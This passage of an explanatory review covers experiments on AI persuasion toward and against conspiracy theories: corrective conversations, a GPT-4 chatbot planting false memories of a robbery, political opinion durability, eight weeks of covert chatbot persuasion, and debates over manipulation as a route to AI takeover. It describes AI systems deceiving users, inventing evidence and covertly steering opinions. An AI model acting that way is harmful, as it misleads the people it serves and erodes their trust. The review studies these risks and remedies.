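| Rise after the promoting conversation | 13.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Fall after the correction | 19.2 points | 15.4 points |
| Final belief compared with the start | 5.8 points lower | 3.2 points lower |
| For comparison: belief after debunking alone | 12.1 points lower | 12.9 points lower |

(The first three rows don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the rises for people's starting beliefs.)

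The participant whose belief in chemtrails had risen from 49 to 99 fell to 10 after the second AI explained, among other things, that the trails are condensation from aircraft. On average, people ended up believing their theory less than they had at the start, so a few minutes of AI persuasion evidently didn't stop them from responding to counterevidence.

The correction also reversed the effect of promotion in Study 4. GPT-4o again wrote the corrections, although newer models had done the persuading and had changed beliefs more than GPT-4o had. A correcting AI therefore doesn't have to be as advanced as the one that misled people, at least when it can read everything the first one wrote.

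Participants in Study 4's debunking condition also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed down. The debunking AI was also allowed to invent evidence, so if people had responded to the correction by dismissing everything the first AI told them, their belief should have risen back towards its starting point.

People who heard the case for a theory and then its rebuttal finished with belief in it about 6 points higher in Study 1, and 10 points higher in Study 2, than people who heard only the case against it (last row of the table). Some of the false persuasion may have lasted through the correction, but the difference may also come from the conversations' different aims. The debunking AI attacked the whole theory, while the correcting AI had to rebut false claims, and most of the promoting AI's claims in these two studies were not false. None of the studies included a group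 that had the corrective conversation without any promotion beforehand, which would show how much each explanation contributes.

### Corrections outside the laboratory

The correction reached every participant within minutes, while the AI's claims were fresh and before anyone had repeated them. If an AI raised belief by 13.6 points among the public, and a correction as strong as the one in Study 1 reached one person in ten, it would lower average belief by only 1.9 points. The people who most need a correction may also be the least likely to look for one.

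The researchers also admitted the deception themselves. Someone running a propaganda chatbot has no reason to do that, and a fact-checker trying to expose it normally won't have the transcript or the system prompt. The admission may also have affected the ratings directly. People who have just confirmed that they probably read false claims might find it awkward to say they still believe them, so part of the 19-point fall could be politeness. A later follow-up would have helped to rule this out, but the third rating was the last.

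### False memories a week later

The closest published test of whether a falsehood planted by an AI lasts concerns memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Most participants then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One question was whether there was a security camera where the robbers had dropped off the car, although they had arrived on foot.

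Some participants answered the misleading questions in a written survey, and some answered them in a chat with a scripted chatbot. Others talked to a "police chatbot" running on GPT-4, which praised and elaborated on answers that fitted the false details. When one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records. That participant later reported having seen the tattoo. A control group took the memory test without answering any misleading questions.

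Everyone took the same memory test on the first day and again about a week later. The researchers hid the study's purpose with a cover story, so presumably no one corrected the false details between the tests.

| Group | False memories the same day | After a week | Excess over control, same day | Excess after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
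| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

Chan and colleagues emphasise that the number of false memories in the GPT-4 group stayed the same after a week. But the control group, who were never asked the misleading questions, made almost twice as many errors after a week as on the first day, perhaps because their memories had faded or because the memory test had mentioned tattoos and cars. Measured against the control group, the chatbot's effect shrank to 64% of its original size.

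That figure may be slightly too low, because someone who already remembers a tattoo can't acquire the same false memory again. In the control group, roughly 11% of the answers that showed no false memory on the day did show one a week later. If the same happened in the GPT-4 group, about 82% of its original false memories would have lasted the week. Both figures are very approximate, because with about 50 people in each group, the 16.4-point gap has a margin of error of about nine points. The true share could be anything from about a third to nearly all.

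After a week, people in the GPT-4 group were also still more confident in their false memories than the control group. That matters in police work, where a confident witness is persuasive. It is less clear what it means for conspiracy theories. Someone who starts to suspect that the moon landings were faked already had an opinion about them, has a reason to care, and can look up the evidence, none of which was true of participants and the robbers' car.

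*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) describes a second experiment from the same group, in which 180 people read an article and some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading summary increased false memories, and a misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports that the misleading treatments also made people less confident about things they had remembered correctly, which Chan and colleagues had not found. The experiment tested only immediate recall, so it adds to the evidence that conversation is an effective way to plant a falsehood but doesn't show how long the falsehood lasts.

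### Political opinions after ten months

Researchers can ethically leave people's political opinions changed after a study, because most policy questions have no correct answer to restore. So the longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far comes from politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems and people arguing for positions on British policy, and found the AI more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers again asked 2,782 of the people who had received these arguments for their opinions.

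| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect after 5 to 10 months | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be zero) | 5% |

The AI's immediate effect, which was about as large as GPT-4o's effect on conspiracy beliefs, mostly disappeared, although a small part was still detectable. In earlier political studies, about a third or slightly more of the effect remained after one month, so opinions seem to keep drifting back well after that. In the same researchers' experiment on charitable donations, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision to give after about four and a half months.

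As in the earlier political studies, these averages mix accurate and inaccurate claims. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was also almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who can't tell that a claim is false has no reason to forget it sooner than a true one, so any difference in how long the beliefs last would have to come from what people read and hear later.

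When AI debunks a conspiracy theory, the drop in belief has not faded the way changes in political opinion do. There is therefore little reason to assume that the rise in belief would fade that way when AI promotes one. If it did, most of a 13-point rise would be gone within a year.

### How quickly fact-checks fade

How belief changes over time matters as much after a correction as without one. Suppose the 13.6-point rise in Study 1 lasted in full while half of the 19.2-point correction wore off. Belief would end up 4 points above its starting level, and the correction would have failed. If half of each wore off, belief would end up about 3 points below the start. The rating taken minutes after the correction is compatible with both outcomes.

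The effects of ordinary fact-checks do fade. Coppock, Gross and colleagues ran eight experiments around the 2020 American election, described in the appendix to *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* (2023). People saw a piece of real misinformation, such as the claim that Joe Biden wore a wire in a debate, or the same misinformation followed by a fact-check, or neither. On average, the misinformation raised belief by 4.3 points and the fact-check then lowered it by 10.5. As with the corrective conversation, the correction at first more than reversed the effect of the misinformation.

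The published article reported that 66% of the fact-checks' effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* corrects these figures, which were left over from an earlier version of the analysis, to 48.9% and 34.3%. The true value of the second figure could easily be zero, and the errata withdraw the claim that the effect was still detectable after more than two weeks.

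The effects also varied widely between claims, which the average doesn't show. The researchers followed six claims for more than two weeks. The fact-check of whether Donald Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children from their parents kept almost all of its effect. The other five had no detectable effect left. Perhaps a correction lasts when it is memorable, or when people want to believe it, but one claim isn't enough to tell which.

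The half that remained after a week is the gap in belief between corrected people and people who had seen neither the misinformation nor the fact-check. Corrected people still believed the false claims about 3 points less on average, so the misinformation generally did not outlast its correction over that week. In one of the 24 tests, about who invented the light bulb, corrected people believed the false claim significantly more a week later than people who had never seen it. With that many tests, one such result could easily be chance.

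These texts were short, and the effect of an AI that answers someone's own reasons may last longer. Coppock and colleagues' persistence figures also don't cover people who saw only the misinformation, so even this large project doesn't show how long belief in an uncorrected falsehood lasts.

### Retracted claims that keep their influence

A person can accept a correction and still reason as though the false claim were true. Psychologists call this the continued-influence effect, which *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* defines as the continuing influence of information on people's memory, reasoning and decisions after someone has explicitly identified it as false. For example, someone might agree that the AI invented secret documents about chemtrails and still feel uneasy when they see a trail in the sky.

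*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reviews this research and concludes that even detailed corrections rarely remove all the effects of a false claim. But these effects don't always remain. In three experiments, *Did he or didn't he?* gave people 27 statements about a man called John, most of them neutral. One was damaging, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and the researchers later retracted it for some readers. They found only mixed evidence that the retracted statement still affected people's impression of John.

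Most of this research used text written by people, but the findings probably apply to AI as well. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found, in an experiment with about 620 people, that misinformation affected people's reasoning about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human. Debunking it afterwards reduced their reliance on it. Discrediting the AI as a source beforehand had no significant effect, though the evidence that such warnings do nothing was weak. This is consistent with the promoting experiments, where belief rose even though the consent form had warned people that information might not be accurate.

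Costello and colleagues would not have detected much continued influence if it had occurred. After the correction, they asked people to rate the focal belief again, but not the general statements about secret groups and cover-ups, or their trust in AI. A falsehood might still have affected the two measures they did not repeat, even after people had given up the theory itself.

### Comparing the figures

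| What changed | Time since | Share of the immediate effect left | Most comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories debunked by AI (2024 experiment) | 2 months | Nearly all | Antisemitic theories |
| Antisemitic theories debunked by AI (Rabb and colleagues) | About 5 weeks | 80% or 49%, depending on the method | 2024 experiment |
| Political opinions changed by AI (2025 experiments) | 1 month | 36% to 42% | Policy opinions below |
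| Policy opinions changed by AI (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% | Political opinions above |
| False election claims corrected by fact-checks (Coppock and colleagues, corrected figures) | 1 week | 49% | Next row only |
| The same, for six of the claims | More than 2 weeks | 34% (could be zero) | Previous row only |
| False details of a crime planted by a chatbot (Chan and colleagues) | 1 week | 64% | None |
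| Conspiracy theories promoted by AI | Not measured | Unknown | None |

The one-week figures are not good evidence that falsehoods (64%) outlast corrections (49%). The first measures what people remembered of a video, and the second measures what they believed about politicians. The chatbot also spent 10 to 20 minutes reinforcing its false details, whereas a fact-check takes perhaps a minute to read. Even without those differences, the margins of error are so wide that the true values could be the same.

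The opposite conclusion, that debunking lasts and promotion doesn't, has even less support, because the bottom row of the table has no number. The table does show that durability varies widely by subject, from just over a third of the belief change remaining after one to two months for political opinions to nearly all of it for debunked conspiracy theories. A fair test of whether true or false persuasion lasts longer would therefore have to use the same kind of claim, the same kind of conversation and the same delay for both.

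### An experiment that could settle it

The claims in such an experiment would have to be harmless if believed, and obscure enough that people seldom come across the answer by accident. That rules out claims about health, money, crime and ethnic groups, but not all conspiracy theories. The theory about Coca-Cola's change of recipe, for example, would do little harm if a few hundred more people believed it for two months.

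Half of the claims would be true and half false. For each kind, one group would hear an AI argue for the claim, another would hear it argue against the claim, and a third would talk about something else. Comparing these six groups would separate the effect of a claim's truth from the effect of arguing for or against it, and account for any drift in the ratings.

Participants would agree in advance that an AI might deceive them about something unimportant, and that they would learn the truth at the end. This kind of consent has a precedent in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where the researchers told the AI that participants had signed a waiver accepting possible deception and would get the correct answers afterwards. Participants in the new experiment would wait two months for the truth instead of a few minutes.

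*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) offers a model for the follow-ups. It used AI conversations to correct common misconceptions, and tested people again after ten days and two months. At two months, 11% of those who discussed their misconceptions with an AI had dropped out, compared with 20% of those who had an unrelated AI conversation and 8% of those who read a textbook. Uneven dropout can distort a comparison. Dropout would also be an ethical problem here, because people who left would miss the final correction. The researchers would need to send it to everyone, and some wouldn't open it, which is another reason to use only harmless claims.

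The experiment could be only slightly larger than the 2024 one. Suppose true and false persuasion each moved belief by 12 points, and after two months the effect of true persuasion was intact while the effect of false persuasion had halved. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 22 points, as they seem to have had in the 2026 studies, about 320 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would then need about 1,900 people at the follow-up, or 2,400 at the start if a fifth dropped out.

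A seventh group could hear a false claim and have the corrective conversation straight away, to show whether the correction lasts. The follow-up should also ask people whether they looked the claim up and whether they remember anyone correcting it. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* describes research that tests memory for corrections as well as belief. Some participants should not rate the claim until the two months are up, since asking them after ten days might prompt them to look it up online.

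An ethics committee might still object that promoting even a harmless theory could make people more prone to conspiracy thinking in general, since there was some sign of this in the 2026 experiments. The researchers could start with a small group and a delay of a few days, and extend the study only if general conspiracy thinking didn't rise.

Costello and colleagues could also ask participants in the 2026 experiments for one more rating, without deceiving anyone else. Everyone in the promoting condition has already had the correction, so contacting them again would do no harm. If their belief had since risen above that of people in the debunking condition by well over the 6 to 10 points that separated the two groups on the day of the experiment, the effect of the false claims would have outlasted at least part of the effect of the correction.

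## What the two directions together say about risk

The experiments measured how far an AI can move one willing person in one sitting. Whether that endangers a society depends on who instructs the AI and how many people talk to it. The argument from equal effects to risk goes roughly like this:

1. A conversation with an AI changes people's beliefs about equally whether the AI argues for something true or something false.
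2. What people believe afterwards therefore depends on which side the AI argued.
3. The model's developer, or whoever writes its system prompt, decides which side that is.
4. Many people have conversations like these.
5. So a developer or operator could lead many people to believe something false.

Promoting false claims and debunking them changed beliefs equally, on average, immediately after the conversation, when the model complied and was free to lie. Costello and colleagues call AI persuasion "truth-blind from the receiver's side", because people can't check claims in the middle of a conversation. But debunking produced more large changes in belief and affected what people would post far more. Requiring the model to tell the truth also made promotion much weaker.

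The argument also assumes that people hear from one AI and nobody else. Someone who asks a second chatbot, or a well-informed friend, may change their mind back. Costello and colleagues think debunking may have an advantage when AIs on both sides compete, because people are more willing to repeat what a debunking AI tells them. A false belief also has to last to do much harm, and nobody has tested whether belief in a conspiracy theory lasts after an AI has promoted it.

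### People reached, compliance and average shift

A campaign's total effect is the number of people it reaches, times the model's compliance rate, times the average shift in belief when the model complies. In an invented example, someone uses a chatbot to promote a conspiracy theory to 100,000 undecided people.

| Invented example | Permissive model | Refusing model |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100,000 | 100,000 |
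| Compliance | 95% | 20% |
| Average rise when the model complies | 20 points | 20 points |
| Total rise | 1,900,000 points | 400,000 points |
| Average rise per person reached | 19 points | 4 points |

If the refusing model also argued against the theory in 60% of conversations, as GPT-5.2 did, and lowered belief by 20 points each time, the campaign would leave people 8 points less convinced on average.

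The total is the product of the three numbers, so a small value for any of them keeps it small. If only one person in a hundred talked to the chatbot, even the permissive model would raise average belief across the 100,000 people by just 0.19 points.

Which compliance rate matters depends on the source of the risk. A propagandist can try several models and use whichever one complies, so the most permissive available model matters most, and one developer's caution protects few people. But most people use chatbots that no propagandist has set up. Their risk depends on how the popular products behave, so the developer of one such product can protect millions of users.

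Developers could also use their models to mislead people. Costello and colleagues warn that if the designers of chatbots and search engines told their models to do this, the models "would comply and likely succeed".

### Who is most easily moved

Costello and colleagues pooled the compliant conversations from all four studies to find out who changed their beliefs most. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics at once for those that predict a larger or smaller effect. For each person, it estimated how different their belief would be after talking to a promoting AI rather than a debunking one. The difference averaged 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter.

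Among personal characteristics, attitudes to AI best predicted the gap. It was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation of extra trust in AI, and 4.2 points narrower among people who used AI often. It was also slightly narrower, by 1.6 points, among people with more education. Women changed their beliefs somewhat more than men, mainly when the AI was debunking. The gap also varied by subject. It was 38.7 points for theories that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, and 18.3 points for theories of a cover-up at Area 51, a secretive American air base.

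Political identification, conservatism, religiosity, race and age made no reliable difference to how much people were persuaded. So a campaign could not easily use a voter file to find the most persuadable people, and there is no sign that one political side is more gullible than the other. The age result also makes it less likely that the newer models had larger effects in Study 4 just because its participants were younger.

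People were not randomly assigned to trust AI or to use it often, so these characteristics may not have caused the difference. Frequent users may have learned to doubt AI by seeing its mistakes, in which case the public should become harder to persuade as AI use spreads. They may also have been more sceptical or better informed to begin with.

The finding about trust suggests that misleading people could make them easier to mislead again, but that this effect would build slowly. In Study 1, trust in AI rose by 0.33 standard deviations after promotion and 0.23 after debunking. If trust itself makes people easier to persuade, the gap in the next conversation would be about 1.8 points wider for the misled group and about 1.2 points wider for the debunking group. Misleading people would therefore make them only about half a point easier to persuade than informing them would.

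### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these studies, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with an AI. A company with a popular chatbot that wanted to persuade its users would have to work its message into conversations about other things. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where users could hardly miss them.

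Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler version in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, running on DeepSeek and Claude models, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In the covert group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

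| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude to basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (could be zero) | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect, partly because many people in the covert group never received the message. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group. They then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the figure had reached 60%.

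The covert effect was small mainly because the argument moved people little when they heard it, and only partly because they heard it rarely. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues estimate that those people moved by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Averaged over the whole covert group, the effect was therefore about a tenth of the open conversation's. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often, but they did not change their minds more. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to be far less persuasive than a sustained case full of information.

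Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while a covert argument might have come weeks before measurement. If the open effect faded as effects did in earlier political studies, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, or four times the covert effect instead of ten. The covert effect was larger among people who had given the chatbot an opening to argue in the last 24 hours (0.099 standard deviations), but still under a third of the immediate open effect.

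A side experiment suggests that people's attention to the subject mattered. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot had either a similar covert instruction to present social media favourably or a neutral instruction to give both sides. This time the covert instruction moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of that shift remained three weeks later.

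People also noticed the covert persuasion, rating the chatbot as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade than the control group did. They were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not measurably change. A company that deployed such a chatbot might therefore lose little business, or lose it only later.

The study may overstate or understate the risk. Opinions about basic income should be easier to change than opinions about abortion or a famous politician, because fewer people hold firm ones. But the instruction was deliberately restrained, and a determined company could train its model to persuade or make it cite biased sources. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material.

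People who wonder about a conspiracy theory, such as whether the moon landings were faked, may ask a chatbot about it, so the chatbot doesn't have to introduce the subject, as it might with basic income. Such questions are a small share of use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But on a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.01% would be 10,000 requests for a voting recommendation each day.

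### What public chatbots say by default

When people raise a conspiracy theory themselves, the chatbot's answer depends on how the developer has set it up. FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (*Just Asking Questions*, 2025) tested this in November 2024 by posing as a casually curious user. They asked seven chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, about nine theories. Five were old and thoroughly debunked, and four concerned recent events, including a claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. Some questions were neutral, while others, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", took the theory for granted.

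Guardrails differed a lot between chatbots and between conspiracy theories. They seemed strongest on national traumas such as September 11 and on topics where a bad answer could make a company look racist. If so, developers were protecting their reputations at least as much as their users' beliefs, and the guardrails could fail to block a theory that wouldn't embarrass anyone. All of these models are now old.

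More recent tests are fairly encouraging. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to write 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026 they asked the six most popular chatbots in the United States these questions. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six corrected the false premise.

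The chatbots also left false stories entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did so more often than either. If a failed answer raised belief in a false story as much as a successful one lowered it, three successes for every failure would still lower belief on average by half as much as a perfect record would. The real balance is probably better, because NPR counted muddled answers as failures. In one of these, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers and noted only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

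Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, got less reassuring results. From February 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about viral claims just before it published its own articles about them. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, many of them about fake or mislabelled pictures of breaking news. Grok, for example, treated a fabricated image of an Iranian children's funeral as real.

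Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Google objected that the test used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims later. The later result is hard to interpret because Full Fact's articles were online by then, and several models had changed to correct answers after an article appeared, often citing it. NPR asked about stories that NewsGuard had already checked, which may be one reason the chatbots it tested did better.

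A chatbot's country of origin also matters. According to Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026), seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time. But Western chatbots can also pass on state propaganda. NewsGuard found Microsoft's Copilot citing a fake news site for a false story that eight million people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. The site was part of a network reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

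Some people don't want a chatbot that corrects them. FitzGerald and colleagues point to concern that conspiracy theorists are getting around guardrails to build chatbots that amplify their theories. Compliance would be close to 100% for such a chatbot, but most of its users would already agree with it. Experiments with undecided people are weak evidence of how it would affect these users. It might make a casual believer certain, which could matter more than a small shift in a large, indifferent audience.

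### The debate over mass persuasion

People who have read the same experiments disagree about how much danger they show. Hinds (2026), in *Can AI persuade us?*, expects AI persuasion to affect public safety, democracy and social cohesion. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, goes furthest, arguing that AI manipulation is still within the human range but could soon exceed it, and that many of the most likely ways for AI to seize power from people depend on manipulation. Linch also argues that persuasion could do great damage without a takeover, by giving people false beliefs when they need to make good decisions about AI.

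Equal effects in the two directions support part of this case, because a more capable persuader may be just as effective when it is wrong. Participants even liked GPT-4o better when it was misleading them. AI can also be a problem without superhuman skill, because one operator can run thousands of competent persuaders at once.

Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, doubts that the persuasion seen in experiments will happen on a large scale. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A million dollars would then persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. The conversations themselves cost almost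 nothing, so most of the money must go on reaching people.

This estimate doesn't apply to a company that owns a popular chatbot, because the company has already paid for its audience. The covert experiment is better evidence for that case, and it supports Simon's view that having users doesn't guarantee having their attention.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, yet there is no evidence of them working outside experiments. This counts against huge effects but not against small ones, because a one-point shift in a national election would be very hard to trace to chatbots. Velez and colleagues point out that a shift of that size could decide a close race.

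Linch agrees about the present, writing in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that they probably don't do so in the world. Linch and Simon disagree about whether attention will remain scarce. Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as persuasive skills, so a better AI could become better at getting people to listen. Simon treats attention as a limit on persuasive AI for the foreseeable future. People who confide in a chatbot every day would be a good group to test this on, since the chatbot already has their attention.

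Writers also disagree about what happens if both sides have persuasive AI. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, considers a pessimistic view in which each side recruits facts for its own purposes and invents them when they run out, until nobody values facts. He replies that some corruption isn't complete corruption. The truth-constraint experiment partly supports this, but truth had an advantage there only because the AI had instructions to stick to it. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, worries about a slow loss of trust in institutions, which could happen even if no campaign persuaded many people of a particular falsehood.

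### Remedies and who would have to adopt them

A good remedy should weaken persuasion toward false claims more than persuasion toward true ones. Limiting how much an AI can write would probably not do this. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that coached human experts could match an AI restricted to human speed and message length. The limit works by reducing the amount of information the AI provides, but information also makes debunking effective.

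| Remedy | Who would have to adopt it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to promote false claims | Developers | A propagandist uses another model |
| Truth constraint | Developers or operators | The operator deletes it, or the model misleads with true statements |
| Correction | Fact-checkers, and chatbot companies that know whom they misled | It arrives late or not at all |
| Disclosure | Operators, probably under a legal duty | People know it's an AI and are persuaded anyway |
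| Independent audits | Outside researchers, with access to the chatbots | The chatbot is private or adapts to each user |

Developers should distinguish refusing to argue for a theory from refusing to discuss it. FitzGerald and colleagues warn that bluntly shutting down a question may do nearly as much harm as endorsing the theory. In NewsGuard tests reported by The Decoder, ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never a year later, while false answers rose from 18% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the change to developers making chatbots answer more prompts and giving them web access.

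Those figures also imply that correct debunking rose from about 51% to 65%, so fewer refusals brought more good answers as well as more bad ones. But among the questions the chatbots did answer, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, so the answers themselves also became less accurate. Restraint in one setting also doesn't guarantee restraint in another. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories in conversation, but *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* (Sood, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT was the easiest chatbot to get fake news articles from.

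**Truth constraints.** In 2021, before these experiments, Owain Evans and colleagues proposed in *Truthful AI* that AI systems should meet a standard of truthfulness by avoiding "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that a system could reasonably have been expected to know were false. They wanted institutions to test systems before and after release, and developers to train directly for truthfulness. Their main worry was that political interests could take control of whoever judges truth and use the standard for censorship and propaganda.

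That worry still applies, because a government that decided which claims counted as conspiracy theories could make every chatbot argue against a true accusation of corruption. If chatbots are as persuasive for false claims as for true ones, this would help the government. Developers now make most of the judgments about which claims count as conspiracy theories. A narrower rule against chatbots inventing documents, witnesses and measurements would require much less agreement about what is true, but it wouldn't stop them from misleading people with true statements.

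Companies that host chatbots could sometimes offer misled users corrective conversations like those in the experiments, since they may have the transcripts and a way to contact them. Fact-checkers can also correct chatbots' answers before they mislead more people, as Full Fact's articles did with some chatbots. For a small organisation, this may be more efficient than reaching every reader, but it only helps people who ask after the correction appears.

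**Disclosure.** A law could require operators to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but this may not protect them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people talked to an AI about matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who believed it was a person argued back more and were harder to persuade. Those who believed it was an AI saw little point in trying to change its mind. Ballot's team found the reverse with vaccine conspiracy theories, and Boissin's found no difference, so the effect of disclosure may depend on the topic.

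Disclosing what an AI has been told to do would be more informative than disclosing that it is an AI. For example, a notice that a political party had instructed a chatbot to argue for its tax policy would at least give people a reason to look for opposing arguments. Such a notice probably wouldn't be enough, though, since earlier warnings didn't stop participants from changing their minds.

Velez and colleagues point out that a covert campaign has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors who regularly ask the same questions could notice when the answers change. Full Fact has begun publishing reports from a public benchmark, starting with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Auditors would also need test accounts with different histories and opinions. The chatbot in the covert experiment argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so an auditor who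 only averaged its answers could have found very little bias.
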